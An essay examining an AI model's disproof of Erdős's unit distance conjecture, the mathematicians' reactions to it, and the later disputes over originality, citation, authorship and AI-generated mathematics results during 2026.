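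The second condition may have been less rare than Bloom suggests. According to The AI Vaults' *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained*, József Solymosi says that several specialists had tried to construct counterexamples over the years. This report is second-hand and gives no details of their attempts. It is also compatible with Bloom's view that most of the effort went into proving the upper bound.

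According to a column for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), the model succeeded simply because it worked on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and kept trying known approaches until one worked. The column adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. But a problem's reputation can hinder language models too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who used GPT-5.2 on easier Erdős problems, found that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to present problems to it as easier than they were.

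### A number theorist who tried

Jacob Tsimerman came closer than most to meeting all four conditions. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree, but made no progress. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires deciding how large the primes and the window should be, whether to take large products, and how much splitting to require. More splitting gives more unit distances but makes suitable fields harder to find.

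Partial attempts would not have encouraged him either, since every fixed field gives only Erdős's rate. Someone who tried degrees 2, 4 and 8 in turn would see no improvement. Even the model dropped the idea of letting the degree grow when it first came up, and returned to it much later.

Tsimerman's experience suggests that faith in Erdős's judgement isn't the whole explanation. He knew the number theory and had looked for a counterexample, but he hadn't spent much time on it. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage here because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

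### Specialisation and attention

Litt suggests that everyone may miss a fairly short solution to a well-known problem because they have settled on a wrong belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. If so, he writes, mathematicians have missed out on some good science because of the incentives to specialise. He compares the result with Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, both of which were short and clever.

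However, the two fields weren't completely separate. Akshay Venkatesh had used infinite sequences of number fields to pack spheres, and other mathematicians had used them to study equiangular lines, which are sets of lines where every two form the same angle. So some people knew both the number theory and its uses in geometry, but they were working on other problems. This suggests that mathematicians missed the result as much for lack of attention as for lack of knowledge. Litt says that so few people work in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, that arguably every problem in it gets too little attention. AI companies, by contrast, run their models through entire lists of problems.

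Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and they had spent as much time looking as they later spent on the model's solution, they would have found one.

This claim assumes a lot of help for the experts. They are told to look for a counterexample, and the choice of experts indicates which area of mathematics to use. Tsimerman, one of the experts, had already tried and failed, although only briefly and without the others. Wood herself concedes much of this, since she sees no particular reason why anyone would have assembled the group or why its members would have agreed to work on the problem. Her claim is therefore about what the experts could have done, and it doesn't contradict Bloom's explanation of why they didn't do it. The sum-product disproof a week later shows how quickly experts can use number fields of growing degree,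 but by then they knew from the model's example that the idea works.

### Difficulty measured in hints

When Timothy Gowers first heard about the result, on a Zoom call with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, which he describes as a big relief. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and eventually getting lucky.

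He makes this intuition more precise with an idea from his research group at Cambridge, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Similarly, the difficulty of a proof would be the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it.

Gowers suggests scoring a hint of k bits by something like 2^k + t rather than by its length alone, because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k possibilities. Here t is the time the expert needs after getting the hint. If t is in hours, for example, a 5-bit hint that leaves 100 hours of work scores 32 + 100 = 132, and a 10-bit hint that leaves 20 hours scores 1,024 + 20 = 1,044.

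The measure also has to account for how surprising a hint is. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit to state, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but it gives more information to someone who firmly believes the conjecture. In information theory, a message of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so this hint carries about 4.3 bits for an expert who gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

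For the unit distance problem, Gowers imagines three hints. The first is to look for a counterexample, and the second is to generalise Erdős's construction. He thinks an expert would then naturally move from the Gaussian integers to the integers of other fields. The third hint, which came from Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the norms of the prime ideals bounded. Sawin thought this would help a lot but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers concludes that the hints are fairly short in total, partly because so many of the ideas were already in the literature. He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof for distinct distances would have needed much longer hints.

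But he and Sawin chose these hints after seeing the solution, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Tsimerman's own attempt is the best evidence against a low score. He was already looking for a counterexample in number fields and had thought of letting the degree grow, so he had the first two hints and half of the third, but what remained still put him off. However, GPT-5.5 later found a disproof with only a small hint, which supports Gowers's estimate if the "expert" is a language model that doesn't tire.

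### Was it original?

Shankar thinks the paper shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He identifies two changes from Erdős's approach: the model varied the field instead of the primes, and it used a tower of fields of growing degree rather than the more usual family of fixed degree.

Neither change was new to mathematics, but applying them to points in a plane was, and nothing in that problem suggests a growing dimension. Shankar says the first change is familiar in arithmetic statistics, where people fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits. Victor Wang adds that objects of growing degree have been decisive in many problems over finite fields and in parts of number theory. Mathematicians usually count this kind of transfer as original when a person does it, and I see no reason to apply a different standard to a model.

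In the companion paper, mathematicians judged the proof by the usual standards. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Tsimerman, who knows the number theory better, would accept the paper for any journal. Litt calls it the first autonomous AI result he finds exciting in itself, and not just as a sign of what is coming.

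Bloom asks whether the proof has taught us anything new about discrete geometry, and his answer is "a moderated yes". It shows that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than people suspected, but it doesn't provide the geometric tools or structural results that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. He had already become less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that the construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's.

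The case for "yes" has grown stronger in the months since then, because the same ideas have settled questions about sums and products, polynomials, isosceles triangles and algorithms. But the reason for moderation remains, since the upper bound on unit distances is still n^(4/3).

### Citation and consent

The missing citations Wood complained about create a problem that didn't exist with human authors. When a person publishes an argument without citing closely related work, other mathematicians assume the person didn't know of it, because professional norms require authors to cite whatever influenced them. A language model is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work, so a missing citation no longer suggests independent discovery. The companion paper helped readers of this proof by supplying many of the references on the same day, but that depended on nine experts being willing to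 read the proof closely.

Wang is concerned about consent. He asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, when they wrote their papers on class field towers, expected an AI to use them for headline results with possible financial consequences. He also asks whether people who put their work online for free mean it to be free for AI as well. The strongest reply is that mathematicians publish theorems so that others can use them, and nobody has ever needed permission. But that custom developed among people who also published their own work and cited each other's, and Wang is asking whether it extends to companies.

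Authorship caused a related dispute. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that the original paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Bubeck defended this as reflecting work across the whole company, and objected to singling out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Most publishers don't allow AI tools as authors because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper.

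In June a group of researchers issued the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. Its main demands, according to Scientific American, include disclosure of AI use, peer review for all papers, and a more level playing field between universities and companies. The declaration also affirms "the humanity of authorship". Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends this position as a political statement, not as a logical consequence of what an author is.

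OpenAI responded on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, arguing that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. The company itself took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. This deals with the publishers' objection but not with Wood's, which is about the earlier authors whose ideas the system used. Within a week, Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the new release had drawn accusations of misconduct.

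In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and denied allegations about the proof's origins. Wood and Gowers then joined seven other mathematicians in an advisory group, AGMAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to a critical statement by mathematicians, but stresses that its members are unpaid and independent of the AI companies.

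AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians how companies should release results. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the norm that authors should understand an argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. In it, AGMAI also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. When OpenAI released its next results on 6 October, it added procedures for revisions and citations and promised better citations, but the results again came from an internal model.

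Mathematicians whose work the models use react differently. Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls those solutions "deeply creative" and says he is stunned. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release and wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) responds by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him for all his new identities. That is a good reply to the Association's objection, but it doesn't address Wang's question about the use of other people's papers.

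Mathematicians still have no common practice for crediting work done with AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI is the author of the Navier–Stokes paper, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November under his own name, with the words "working with Claude".

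### The judgements of May and the results since

Gowers bet in May that progress would continue and AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. OpenAI's ten results of 1 August largely proved him right. They included the first example of a non-sofic group, which settled a central question in group theory, and a lower bound in Ramsey theory that he hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

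In a post of 12 August, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed that nearly all the most famous AI results, including the unit distance result, were examples or counterexamples. He thought this was because models know a great deal and can keep trying after many failed attempts, which suits certain ways of searching for examples. He didn't think they have a special talent for such statements, since proofs of every kind involve finding suitable objects. They also seemed to him to lack a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it would often claim to have reduced the question to a narrower one, and after five such reductions there was still no obvious progress.

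The October release largely ended the pattern. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which OpenAI lists 63% as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples. The most striking result is a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½, and the model proved that none has real part above 7/8. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had thought such a result "complete science fiction". In May Gowers had compared the unit distance proof to an *Annals* paper. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a mathematician's remark that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal".

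So Gowers's relief that the model had only found a counterexample didn't last long. His explanation that models succeed by trying many things is harder to judge. The average October result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, almost eleven for each one that produced a result to report. If the failures took as much computing power as the successes, the average including failures is about 32 hours per result. That is still modest, although the zeta function proof didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took far more.

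Gowers also set a test for whether models had caught up with people more broadly. They would have to produce a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a completely unexpected method and led to a flurry of further work. The unit distance proof also led to a flurry of work, but its method generalised a known one. Leech and colleagues rate the zeta function proof as low in originality because its main contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Sauer's reaction shows that experts can disagree about originality even for results in their own area. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that if a model passes the test, people will argue about whether the method was already in its training data.

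Litt had written in May that AI's impact on algebraic and arithmetic geometry was minimal, and that he didn't expect this to last. That changed less than five months later with the October results, which include a solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. The problem asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The solution relies on two other new results, both about central objects of arithmetic geometry.

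Wood objected that the May announcement didn't show how often AI systems fail. OpenAI partly addressed this with its October figures, which show that the model produced results for about 9% of the problems it tried. Wood had also worried about convincing but wrong proofs, and formal proofs now protect against these much better than they did in May. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. But only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, so Wood's warning still applies to results checked only by human readers.

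The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown on another limit in August, which was that the model behind the ten results wasn't building new branches of mathematics. The October release does little to test whether this has changed, because it mostly answers questions people had already asked. Gowers had guessed in May that AI would soon be good at building theories and asking questions too.

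The Riemann hypothesis was solved on 20 November, six months after the unit distance announcement. In August, *Scientific American* had written that it was no closer to being solved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

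The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes Bloom's question about what a result teaches us more pressing. A complete version of the unit distance proof fits on a few pages, and Bloom stressed how much people had improved it by digesting it. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and computers have checked every step. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians are now searching the proof for new ideas and reading a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.
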